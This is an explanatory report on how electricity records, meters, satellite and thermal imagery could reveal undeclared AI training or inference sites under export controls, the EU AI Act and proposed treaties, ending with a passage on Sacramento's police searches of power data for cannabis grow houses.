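# Detecting Unauthorized AI Training and Inference from Electricity Use

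## What counts as unauthorized computing, and what a power meter records

Large AI systems run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which use a lot of electricity. Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by running large amounts of data through it. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips running for months. Because the chips cannot run without power, researchers who work on AI rules have proposed electricity data as one way to find undeclared computing sites or check what a known site is doing. Police forces and utilities have similarly long used electricity records to look for indoor cannabis farms, and more recently for cryptocurrency mines.

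Electricity data can point to a violation only if some rule makes the computing unlawful. As of December 2026, fewer such rules exist than the proposals might suggest.

### The rules

Most bans on training AI models are still proposals. The rules in force are narrower. Some control who may obtain chips or rent time on them, and others require developers to tell a government what they are doing.

The strictest rules in force are US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, requires exporters to get a licence before they send advanced AI chips to certain countries. The requirement also depends on where the customer is headquartered. In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for chips meant for any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or Macau. Exporters can get some of these licences. The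 law firm Baker McKenzie describes a January 2026 rule under which BIS reviews certain sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, where it previously presumed refusal.

In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS gave the opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside the export regulations, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips it could not have imported by renting them in a third country's data center. BIS (2026) said that a new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, was meant to close that route.

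The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit applies to a single data center or to several that operate as one over a network. The licence requirement also applies when someone switches chips already abroad from a permitted use to this one. Data centers that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The same rule added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS issued in January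 2025 and never enforced.

Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick among researchers, peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit therefore corresponds to roughly 760 H100s. With their servers and cooling, these would draw a little under one megawatt, about as much as a large office building, which is a small load to search for. Whether the service is unlawful depends on who the customer is and whether the exporter has a licence, and electricity records contain neither fact.

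The European Union's AI Act relies on developers to report models trained with very large amounts of computation. It sets its thresholds in FLOP, or floating-point arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), training with more than 10^23 FLOP is a sign that a model is "general-purpose". Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes "systemic risk", as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. The consolidated text in the Commission's *Article 52* then requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. If the Commission discovers such a model without having been notified, it may designate the model as having systemic risk on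 its own initiative. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information and access to models, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and order a model off the market.

So a training run of 10^25 FLOP is lawful in Europe, but failing to report it is an offence. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government, along with their security and risk management practices, from October 2023 until the order was revoked in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). No such federal duty is in force now. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most capable models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws' common elements as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.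 Under California's law, companies design and disclose their own risk management and public bodies check the claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). None of these rules requires developers to get a permit for training.

The proposed treaties go much further. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have countries ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP up, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s' worth of chips outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

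### Power, energy and where to measure them

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity at a given moment, measured in watts. Energy is power added up over time. A chip that draws 700 watts for ten hours uses 7,000 watt-hours, or 7 kilowatt-hours (kWh), and a utility bills for that total. The load is the power a customer, building or machine is drawing from its supply.

A meter reports at intervals and averages out any changes in load between readings. Suppose a site's load swings between 6 and 12 megawatts every second or so. A meter that logs energy every 15 minutes will show 2.25 megawatt-hours in each interval, the same as for a site with a steady load of 9 megawatts. That record is good enough for billing, but it omits the swings, which may be the only evidence of what the machines were doing.

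Power is usually measured at five places between the grid and the chip. The intervals below are typical, but equipment varies a good deal.

| Measuring point | What one reading covers | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|
| Utility's customer meter | Everything the customer takes from the grid | 15 minutes to an hour |
| Facility meter | A whole building or site, cooling and lighting included | A second to several minutes; faster with special instruments |
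| Rack | One cabinet of servers | A second to a minute |
| Chip's supply cable | One chip or circuit board | Thousands of readings a second, or more |
| Chip's own counters | One chip | About a second |

A customer meter and a facility meter can measure power on the same cable. They differ mostly in ownership and purpose. The utility keeps the customer meter for billing, while an operator (the party that runs the computers) or an inspector installs a facility meter to monitor the site in more detail.

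The lower rows of the table give cleaner evidence because a chip's reading excludes air conditioning and neighbouring machines. Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier to recognise hidden training from nine of the chip's counters, read once a second: power draw, temperature, how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host computer. Reading the counters does not measurably slow the work. They do not contain the model or its data, so they are easier for a company to accept than an inspection of its software.

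The lower rows also require more access and more trust. An outside party can obtain a utility's records without the operator's help, and the utility has its own commercial reason to keep the meter accurate. Readings from a chip's counters reach outsiders through software that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume hardware protections that stop an operator from switching the counters off or feeding in false values, and their results for an operator who would try this depend on those protections. They ran one independent check, on a desktop computer, by logging the whole machine's draw with a household smart plug during 49 of their test workloads and comparing it with the power that the chip reported. The equivalent for a data center would be a meter that the operator does not own.

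### Finding, classifying and counting

A verifier (the outside party that checks) may want to find out whether there is a computing site at a given place, what kind of work a known site is running, or how much it has computed. People often conflate these three tasks when they discuss "detecting AI from electricity use". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats finding AI computers and checking what known computers are doing as separate policy goals with different methods.

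Their views on the three tasks also differ. For finding, they would rather track chips through the supply chain than rely on detecting secret data centers, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because developers are getting better at spreading one run over many sites. For classifying, they thought in 2024 that measures such as power consumption would probably not work well against a government determined to cheat, but might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code. For counting, they describe "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips have done and the verifier checks the entries. The two then work out whether enough unexplained chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) remain for a forbidden run.

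Each rule requires a different mix of these tasks. Enforcing a cap of 16 H100s outside monitored sites means finding larger clusters, since any such cluster breaks the rule whatever its chips are doing. The American remote-access rule also concerns capacity, so the relevant electrical quantity is power, but a verifier must learn who the customers are by other means. The European thresholds apply to accumulated computation, so the relevant quantity is energy, and a verifier must first separate training from everything else at the site. A treaty that banned large training runs but allowed inference would require all three tasks.

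### From operations to kilowatt-hours

The European Commission (2025) has published, for developers who must report, a simple formula for the amount of computation in a training run:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak that the chips achieve. A verifier who has only electricity data must use the formula backwards, starting from a threshold to find the chip-hours needed to reach it, and then the energy those chip-hours would use.

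A run at the former US threshold of 10^26 FLOP would use about 70 to 90 gigawatt-hours (GWh), roughly what 7,000 or 8,000 American homes use in a year. This estimate assumes that each H100 sustains 4×10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of its peak. One chip then performs 1.44×10^18 operations in an hour, so the run takes about 69 million chip-hours. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the server, network and cooling brings the total to between 1 and 1.3 kilowatts.

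How conspicuous a training run is depends on how quickly the operator wants to finish it. On 10,000 chips the run takes about 290 days at a steady 10 to 13 megawatts, while on 100,000 chips it takes 29 days at 100 to 130 megawatts. Both sites use the same amount of energy, but the second draws ten times as much power, so a search for unusually large loads would be more likely to find it. Measuring total energy over the full run would not distinguish the two.

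The same arithmetic gives the electricity behind the other thresholds.

| Training compute | Where the figure comes from | H100-hours | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Proposed treaty: approval and monitoring begin | 6,900 | 7–9 MWh |
| 10^23 FLOP | EU: sign of a general-purpose model | 69,000 | 70–90 MWh |
| 10^24 FLOP | Proposed treaty: ban begins | 690,000 | 700–900 MWh |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU: presumed systemic risk, duty to notify | 6.9 million | 7–9 GWh |
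| 10^26 FLOP | US reporting order, revoked January 2025 | 69 million | 70–90 GWh |

Runs at the bottom of the range would be hard to detect with any meter. A run of 10^22 FLOP uses less electricity than an average American home does in a year. Sixteen H100s could finish it in 18 days while drawing 16 to 21 kilowatts, and a whole-house electric water heater can draw as much. The same 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which helps explain why the draft treaty pairs its ban with a cap on small clusters.

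These figures are less certain than they look, mainly because of U. In one example, the Commission assumes that H100s achieve half their peak and calculates that 370,000 chip-hours yield 6.5×10^23 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need 56 million chip-hours instead of 69 million. At 30% of peak, it would need 94 million. Developers only have to be accurate to within 30%, and they know N and L exactly. They can also use a method that a verifier at the meter can't. For many language models, the total is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) in the training data. With 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, this gives 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

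The legal rules for counting computation also make electricity use harder to interpret. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The same chips, drawing much the same power for the same month, could therefore legally count as doing about twice as much computing. The Commission counts computation that generates private training data, including samples the developer discards, but excludes safety evaluations and exploratory experiments that only inform the researchers. The meter records the electricity used for all of this work, so even perfect electricity data for a site can give only an upper limit on how much computing the site contributed to a run.

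### Four rates

Any method that flags suspicious sites will miss some violations and wrongly flag some innocent operators. Four quantities describe how often these errors happen, and an anti-theft gate at a shop door shows how they differ. Suppose 1,000 shoppers leave in a day, 20 of them with unpaid goods. The gate beeps for 16 of those 20 and for 49 of the other 980.

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real violations, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The detection rate is the share of real violations that the method flags, which is 16 in 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, which is 49 in 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, which is 16 in 65, or about 25%.

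In the shop, three-quarters of the alarms are false even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%, because honest shoppers vastly outnumber thieves. Precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, falls further as violations get rarer, even if the gate itself stays the same. Accuracy, the share of all cases a method gets right, can also mislead, since a gate that never beeped would catch no thieves but still be right for 98% of shoppers.

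Researchers often call the detection rate "recall" or "sensitivity" and the false-alarm rate the "false-positive rate". Rahman and Tajdari report a precision of 97.4% for their classifier, but training made up 867 of the 1,404 runs they collected, a far higher base rate than an inspector of ordinary data centers should expect.

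## Finding an undeclared computing site by its electricity use

An undeclared site is one that its operator is required to report but has not. To find one by electricity use among millions of grid customers, a verifier can pick out the large loads, keep those that run high and flat day and night, rule out customers whose business explains their use, and check the rest by some other means. Police hunting for cannabis farms and utilities hunting for illegal cryptocurrency mines have worked in much the same order. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, five of which include power monitoring as a way to find hidden sites.

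### From the customer list to a suspect

A customer that wants 100 megawatts (MW) from the grid has to ask the utility for a connection, and the utility usually has to build a substation, a yard of transformers that steps the voltage down, before much power flows. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that in May 2025 the Memphis utility announced that Colossus, a very large AI training site owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, was receiving 150 MW and had requested another 150. A verifier who has the utility's help hardly needs to search for sites this large, because the utility receives the request before it supplies the power.

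Requests for grid capacity are a poor guide to what gets built, though. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (US Energy Information Administration, 2024) reports that cryptocurrency miners had asked the Texas grid operator for 41 gigawatts of new capacity, and the operator had approved planning studies for 9.

Without the utility's help, a verifier can still look in satellite images for the substations that a large load needs and roughly estimate their capacity from their size. At Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists inferred that one substation could carry about 150 MW because it was about as big as another whose planned capacity the utility had published. The utility's announcement was consistent with that estimate. The Federation warns that a substation beside a data center may serve other customers.

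The verifier then checks how each large load varies over time, which requires only hourly readings. An office uses much less electricity at night than by day, while servers and their cooling can run around the clock. The load factor, which is the average load as a percentage of the peak, measures this difference. A constant load has a load factor of 100%. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (2026) models a site with a nominal 100 MW of computing equipment, using a load-shape tool from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In its main case, the site averages 83 MW over the year and peaks at 88 MW, a load factor of about 95%.

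A search for flat loads would miss some data centers and flag many factories. The Berkeley tool also has data center profiles that rise during business hours or follow customers' demand, as one might expect at a site that mostly answers questions for people who are awake. *Uncertainty quantification in load profiles with rising EV and PV adoption* (2025) sorted 50 industrial customers by their weekday loads into three types, one of which held steady day and night.

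Finally, the utility can rule out customers whose loads it can already explain, such as a paper mill it has supplied at the same address for thirty years. This should leave a short list of large, flat, unexplained loads. The list's length depends mostly on the size of site the verifier is looking for.

### Down the size ladder

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, worked out how well each search method works as sites get smaller. They measured site size in H100-equivalents (one is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip) and went down in steps of ten. The table gives their ratings for a site whose operator does not try to hide it. The third column uses the earlier assumption that an H100 sustains about 40% of its peak speed.

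| H100-equivalents | Power | Training run it could finish in 29 days | Customers with similar loads | Power records | Images from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | 10^26 FLOP | Smelters, large cryptocurrency mines | Work | Satellites and aircraft work |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | 10^25 FLOP | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, plus mines, factories and large campuses | Work partly | Satellites and aircraft work |
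| 1,000 | 1–1.3 MW | 10^24 FLOP | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers worldwide, plus hospitals, hotels and cold stores | Work partly | Satellites fail, aircraft work partly |
| 100 | 100–130 kW | 10^23 FLOP | Millions of US businesses | Fail | Satellites and aircraft fail |

The data center counts come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who gave the range for sites above 10 MW with 70% confidence and thought it was probably too low. They did not estimate the number of sites above 1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten placed that number between the top of the 10 MW range and 30,000, Pilz and Heim's upper estimate for sites above 100 kW.

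Satellites and aircraft miss smaller sites mainly because those sites have less conspicuous cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. To remove 10 MW of heat, operators install cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are easy to see and are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. The computers at a 10 MW site would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building would stand out.

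A 1 MW site needs only air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same ones. A site of 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of US commercial buildings. An aircraft sees a site from closer and at a more oblique angle than a satellite, which helps a little at 1 MW. But the aircraft needs permission to fly over, and a government that is hiding a site can refuse it.

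Koopmanschap and Barten give much lower ratings when the operator is trying to hide. In that case, they rate power records, satellites and aircraft as partly effective at 100,000 H100-equivalents and ineffective at every smaller size. They conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they describe this part of their analysis as under-investigated.

Rules with low thresholds are hard to enforce this way because small sites can break them. A 10 MW site could complete a run at the European Union's notification threshold in a month, and satellites can still pick out a site of that size if nobody disguises it. The ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts at what a 1 MW site could do in a month, and the treaty's cap on unmonitored chips corresponds to a site well below the smallest size considered here. The American remote-access limit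 also corresponds to a site of about 1 MW.

As chips become more efficient, a verifier will have to look for sites that draw less power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, computing that needs 10 MW today would need 1 MW in about five years, so a verifier looking for the same capability would have to find sites drawing a tenth of the power. Large sites already show the trend. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and uses 237 MW for computing, or about 1.2 kW each. By the third quarter of 2028, it projects 904,000 on 395 MW, or about 0.44 kW each.

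### What else draws ten megawatts

A steady 10 MW load is hard for a utility to overlook because it is drawn through one connection, but the utility sees only how much power the customer takes and when. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously at this scale, as do some hospital and university campuses.

Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match because they are also buildings full of processors running at full load. EIA had identified 137 of them in the United States by early 2024. It could estimate the maximum load of 101 of these, which totaled 10,275 MW, or about 102 MW each on average. The average mine among those 101 could therefore draw as much power as 100,000 H100s.

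EIA collects the country's electricity data, but its staff built their list of cryptocurrency mines from trade publications, company accounts, news articles, internet searches and mining firms' replies to members of Congress. They explained that mines are hard to identify among millions of customers because they range in size from single workstations to huge data centers, and that mines move in search of cheaper power. In January 2024 the agency got emergency clearance to survey miners directly, but it later discontinued the survey. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed better tracking of mines among the federal government's options.

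That is discouraging for anyone hoping to pick AI sites out of ordinary power statistics. But EIA was not searching customers' hourly meter readings for flat loads, so we can't judge from its experience how well such a search would have worked.

Meter readings might distinguish some cryptocurrency mines from AI sites. Miners in places with fluctuating prices cut their use when power is expensive, and in Texas many are paid to switch off when the grid is short of power. A large load that drops out on the hottest afternoons is more likely to be a mine than a training run, whose operator loses money when expensive chips stand idle. This difference may not last, because AI sites could also start to vary their use. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* models AI sites that shift some of their work so that they need a smaller grid connection.

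The size of a large electrical load reveals little about its purpose. In Rockdale, Texas, two cryptocurrency mines now occupy the site of a former aluminium smelter. Their operators estimate that each could need up to 500 MW. A utility that recorded only how many megawatts each customer drew would have trouble telling the mines from the smelter.

### Confirming a suspect from above

Power data can show the address of an unexplained load but not what is inside the building. Satellite images give good clues to what a building is for, but they cover only the places somebody has thought to look. A verifier would need both to become suspicious of a plain warehouse that draws 10 MW.

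The clearest test of searching by image alone comes from a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the detection rate could drop sharply anywhere in that gap. The 10,000 rung of the ladder rests largely on this one analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. They report no false-alarm rate, which a search of a whole country would need. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, it would produce a thousand false leads per million buildings scanned.

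The research group Epoch AI has been building a public database of large AI data centers one site at a time. According to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity when it launched in November 2025. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

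Tripling the coverage in a year from mostly public sources is impressive, but 46% is not a detection rate. The database deliberately favours the largest sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out any that opened before 2024, so much of the missing capacity may be at sites that are easy to find. On the other hand, most of the companies in it did not hide what they were building. Epoch AI expects to miss obscure sites that no news report or existing database mentions, and says that data centers under 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing.

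Its researchers usually get their first lead from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media, then turn to satellite images. News reports alerted them to Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They scanned images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. A verifier with utility records could start from an unexplained electrical load instead of a news report.

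Close up, Epoch AI tells a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory by the combination of cooling equipment outside the building or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. It also uses the cooling equipment to estimate the site's load independently. A model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts the type, size and number of units into cooling capacity, and then into power. At Google's Omaha site, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each. The model estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

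Where Epoch AI had another reference figure, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. It expects four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The model can be badly wrong if someone misidentifies the equipment. The researchers once mistook air-cooled units at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

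A trained imagery analyst writing for the Federation of American Scientists concluded that ordinary satellite photographs are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can be too generic to recognise. This agrees better with Epoch AI's experience than with Clymer's perfect score above 10 MW, and a verifier would be wise to assume that some lead is needed before turning to satellite images.

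Photographs also cannot show whether a finished building is running, but thermal images can. In December 2025 SatVu, a company that sells such images, released one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale with 3.5-metre pixels (SatVu, 2025). *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the warm chillers, transformers and electrical yards indicate which parts of the campus are working and which are dormant. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu claims that investors can see a data center start up days or weeks before its owner announces it. SatVu gives no error rates for these uses and has a commercial interest in promoting them. A bitcoin mine gives off the same kind of heat as an AI site, so a thermal image cannot distinguish the two, and it can confirm that a large load is computing only when other evidence has already ruled out a smelter.

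Someone eventually has to inspect a suspected site in person. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, recommends combining such inspections with satellite and infrared images and with records from companies that supply data centers. These companies sell many specialised parts besides chips, so a site missing from one supplier's records might appear in another's. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million chips untraced. That would be a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

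### Power that never passes a utility's meter

All of this assumes that the site buys its electricity from a utility and the utility will share its records. If the site generates its own power or takes it directly from a power plant, the utility has nothing to record. Cryptocurrency miners have done this openly for years to save money. Some have set up beside gas wells, and one Pennsylvania mine takes its power directly from the nuclear plant next door.

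On-site generation is also becoming common at AI data centers. Some developers install gas turbines so that they can open before the grid connection is ready. Epoch AI expects almost all of these sites to connect eventually, but a verifier who relied on utility records might not find them until then. Koopmanschap and Barten worry that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own power will make off-grid sites unremarkable. Governments could generate even more power off the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s, and conclude that a state might be able to generate substantial power covertly.

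Generators can be spotted without the utility's records, however. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, and by then the company was allowed 15 permanent turbines.

The output figures that power plants report to a government can also reveal a computing site nearby. EIA collects generation figures from nearly every American power plant, and it followed five small ones in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania where cryptocurrency miners had moved in. Their combined output rose sharply from 2021, and the share used on the premises grew. EIA already knew about the miners from press articles and company reports, so this was only a check on known sites. Still, it is reasonable to search for plants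 that suddenly start using their own electricity.

The need for the utility's cooperation is harder to avoid. Within one country, access to the utility's records is a legal question, but between countries, the government under suspicion may own the utility or be able to tell it what to hand over. Satellite observation requires no one's permission, which is one reason Koopmanschap and Barten would use it as the first filter at 10 MW and above, then narrow the list with power records where a verifier can get them.

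### Could a site hide underwater?

Companies have already put small data centers on the seabed, where cold water cools them. Microsoft ran one off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, with 864 servers drawing 240 kW, and formally ended the project in 2024. Baker and colleagues had listed underwater sites among those that inspectors and satellites would struggle to find. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether anyone could build an underwater data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and whether others would notice it. The paper estimates that such a site would draw 150 to 200 MW.

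Teague and colleagues found that supplying power to a cluster on the seabed would be feasible, since submarine cables already carry several times as much. Maintenance would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Some of the most common repairs involve unplugging a part and plugging it back in, or wiping dust off a cable, and nobody can do that inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. An operator could install a lot of spare equipment instead. Teague and colleagues think only a well-resourced state would accept the cost and delay, and only if secrecy mattered more to it than efficiency.

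The heat from such a site would probably not reveal it once it was running. Teague and colleagues estimated the warming by dividing the site's heat output by the heat capacity of the water that flows past. Their estimate for calm fresh water was about 0.7°C at the surface, and up to 2.4°C in summer, when the warm upper layer mixes less with the water below. Sea-surface temperature varies naturally by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in the steadier ocean basins, and they expect this variation to hide the warming along most open coasts.

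Sound is slightly more promising. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, 100 or 120 hertz. An underwater microphone could pick up a site this size from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometres away, though the researchers call this an order-of-magnitude estimate. Territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from the coast, so the listener would usually need the host country's consent or a covert sensor. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same pitch, so identifying the source would probably take an underwater drone with sonar, which a treaty would have to allow expressly.

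Building the site would be far more visible than running it. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and Teague and colleagues guess that 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables of the necessary size. Satellites can follow those ships, detect any that switch off their tracking signals, and watch the few shipyards able to make large pressure vessels. This monitoring would miss a cable laid before it began, though repair visits might still reveal the site.

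Electricity records would cover many underwater sites as well as they cover sites on land. Microsoft's capsule drew its power from the shore grid, and so do those the Chinese company Highlander operates off Hainan. The utility would record the same 150 MW load whether the computers were on the seabed or in a field. Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites a less likely way to evade a treaty than underground sites or data centers in ordinary-looking industrial buildings, because those are easier to repair and attract less attention during construction.

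## What searches for cannabis grow houses found

Police searched electricity records for cannabis farms hidden in houses long before anyone proposed searching them for AI sites. The best-documented program ran for about a decade in Sacramento, California. A lawsuit then made its emails, customer lists and procedures public, and in January 2026 Sacramento County Superior Court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) barred the local utility from handing over customer lists by zip code.

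### A grow house on the meter

Cannabis needs strong light, and indoor growers run their lamps on a schedule. The City of Sacramento told the court in its *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025) that growers commonly give young plants 18 hours of light and 6 of darkness, then switch to 12 hours of each when the plants mature.

Indoor growers at the time commonly used 1,000-watt lamps. Sixteen such lamps would add 16 kilowatts (kW) to a house's load for 12 or 18 hours, starting at the same minute every day. In a 30-day month they would use 5,760 kWh at 12 hours a day and 8,640 kWh at 18. Fans and air conditioning add more, because nearly all the lamps' electricity ends up as heat. A typical household might use less than 1,500 kWh in a month, according to *Lawsuit*, a 2022 CBS News report on the Sacramento case.

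A grow house therefore uses several times as much electricity each month as a neighbouring home. Its hourly readings form a block, while an ordinary home's peak around breakfast and dinner. The lamps stay on long enough for hourly readings to show the block.

Some growers steal their electricity, so the customer's meter misses it. *Spanish energy operator Endesa catches 29 cannabis farms in Malaga province* (Triguero, 2026) reports that the utility opened 29 theft investigations linked to cannabis there in the first half of 2026, covering more than 3 million kWh. If the farms used this electricity at a steady rate over the six months, each drew about 24 kW on average, as much as 60 local homes. The cannabis cases made up about 1% of Endesa's theft investigations in the province but 14% of the stolen energy. A utility can look for theft by comparing what it delivers with what it bills. In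 a California case described by the City of Sacramento, a utility put a second meter on the pole outside a house and found a large gap between the two meters' readings.

### How Sacramento searched

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) is a public utility with about 650,000 customers. Its smart meters send hourly readings every four hours. Around 2014, a police captain arranged for police to request lists of heavy users from SMUD from time to time.

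In its final form, the search began about every three months, when a police employee asked SMUD, zip code by zip code, for homes that had used at least 2,800 kWh in the previous month. The police removed addresses outside the city and sent the list back. SMUD's analysts then checked the hourly readings of the remaining homes for a 12-hour or 18-hour cycle and returned the names, addresses and monthly totals for those that had one. The City stressed that the police never received the hourly readings.

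Homes that used between 2,800 and 8,000 kWh a month generally got a letter warning that someone might be growing cannabis there illegally and giving them 30 days to correct any violation. If nobody replied, the police usually asked SMUD for fresh data and investigated if the pattern had continued. Homes above 8,000 kWh generally got no letter, and officers investigated them straight away, for example by driving past or looking at online maps. They applied for a search warrant if they thought they had enough evidence.

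The threshold was much higher when the program began. *Stipulation Regarding Voluminous Evidence* (2025), filed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital-rights group behind the lawsuit, contains a table of police requests that the petitioners and the City agreed on. The threshold in these requests fell from 7,000 kWh a month in November 2014 to 5,000 in 2015, 4,000 in 2017, 3,000 in 2019 and 2,800 by 2023. The City said that growers had adopted more efficient equipment, so the police had to look for smaller loads. Each reduction also brought the threshold closer to what ordinary large households use.

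Some officers confused power with energy. In one 2015 request, the county sheriff's office asked for homes using "over 5,000 watts". On several city forms, officers asked for homes using "4kWh and higher", an amount an ordinary household uses in a few hours. The analysts evidently understood that the officers meant thousands of kilowatt-hours per month.

Officers and analysts also wrote as though the readings were close to proof. In May 2016 an officer who had asked for homes above 5,000 kWh invited the analyst to go lower if that would "still almost guarantee a grow". The analyst sent 222 addresses, all labelled "growing". But SMUD's *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025) argued in court that any explanation of a usage pattern is a guess until somebody sees the equipment. That position is sounder, but the police had been receiving addresses labelled "growing".

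EFF counted more than 33,000 tips from SMUD to the police about supposedly high-usage homes. Besides the city police, the tips went to the county sheriff and to police in the nearby cities of Elk Grove and Rancho Cordova, who received some lists with lower thresholds. In February 2020 the sheriff's office asked about homes using between 1,000 and 3,000 kWh in two zip codes, and SMUD sent 21 addresses using 2,000 to 3,000 kWh.

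### Innocent high users

In a statement that EFF published, Alfonso Nguyen, a Sacramento County resident who uses a wheelchair, describes two visits from sheriff's deputies. The first came at about nine in the evening, some time between 2015 and 2017. A deputy pushed open the door, pushed Nguyen's wheelchair aside and searched the house without a warrant, but found nothing. Nguyen's lawyers believe that SMUD's data prompted this visit, but they have less evidence for that than for the second visit.

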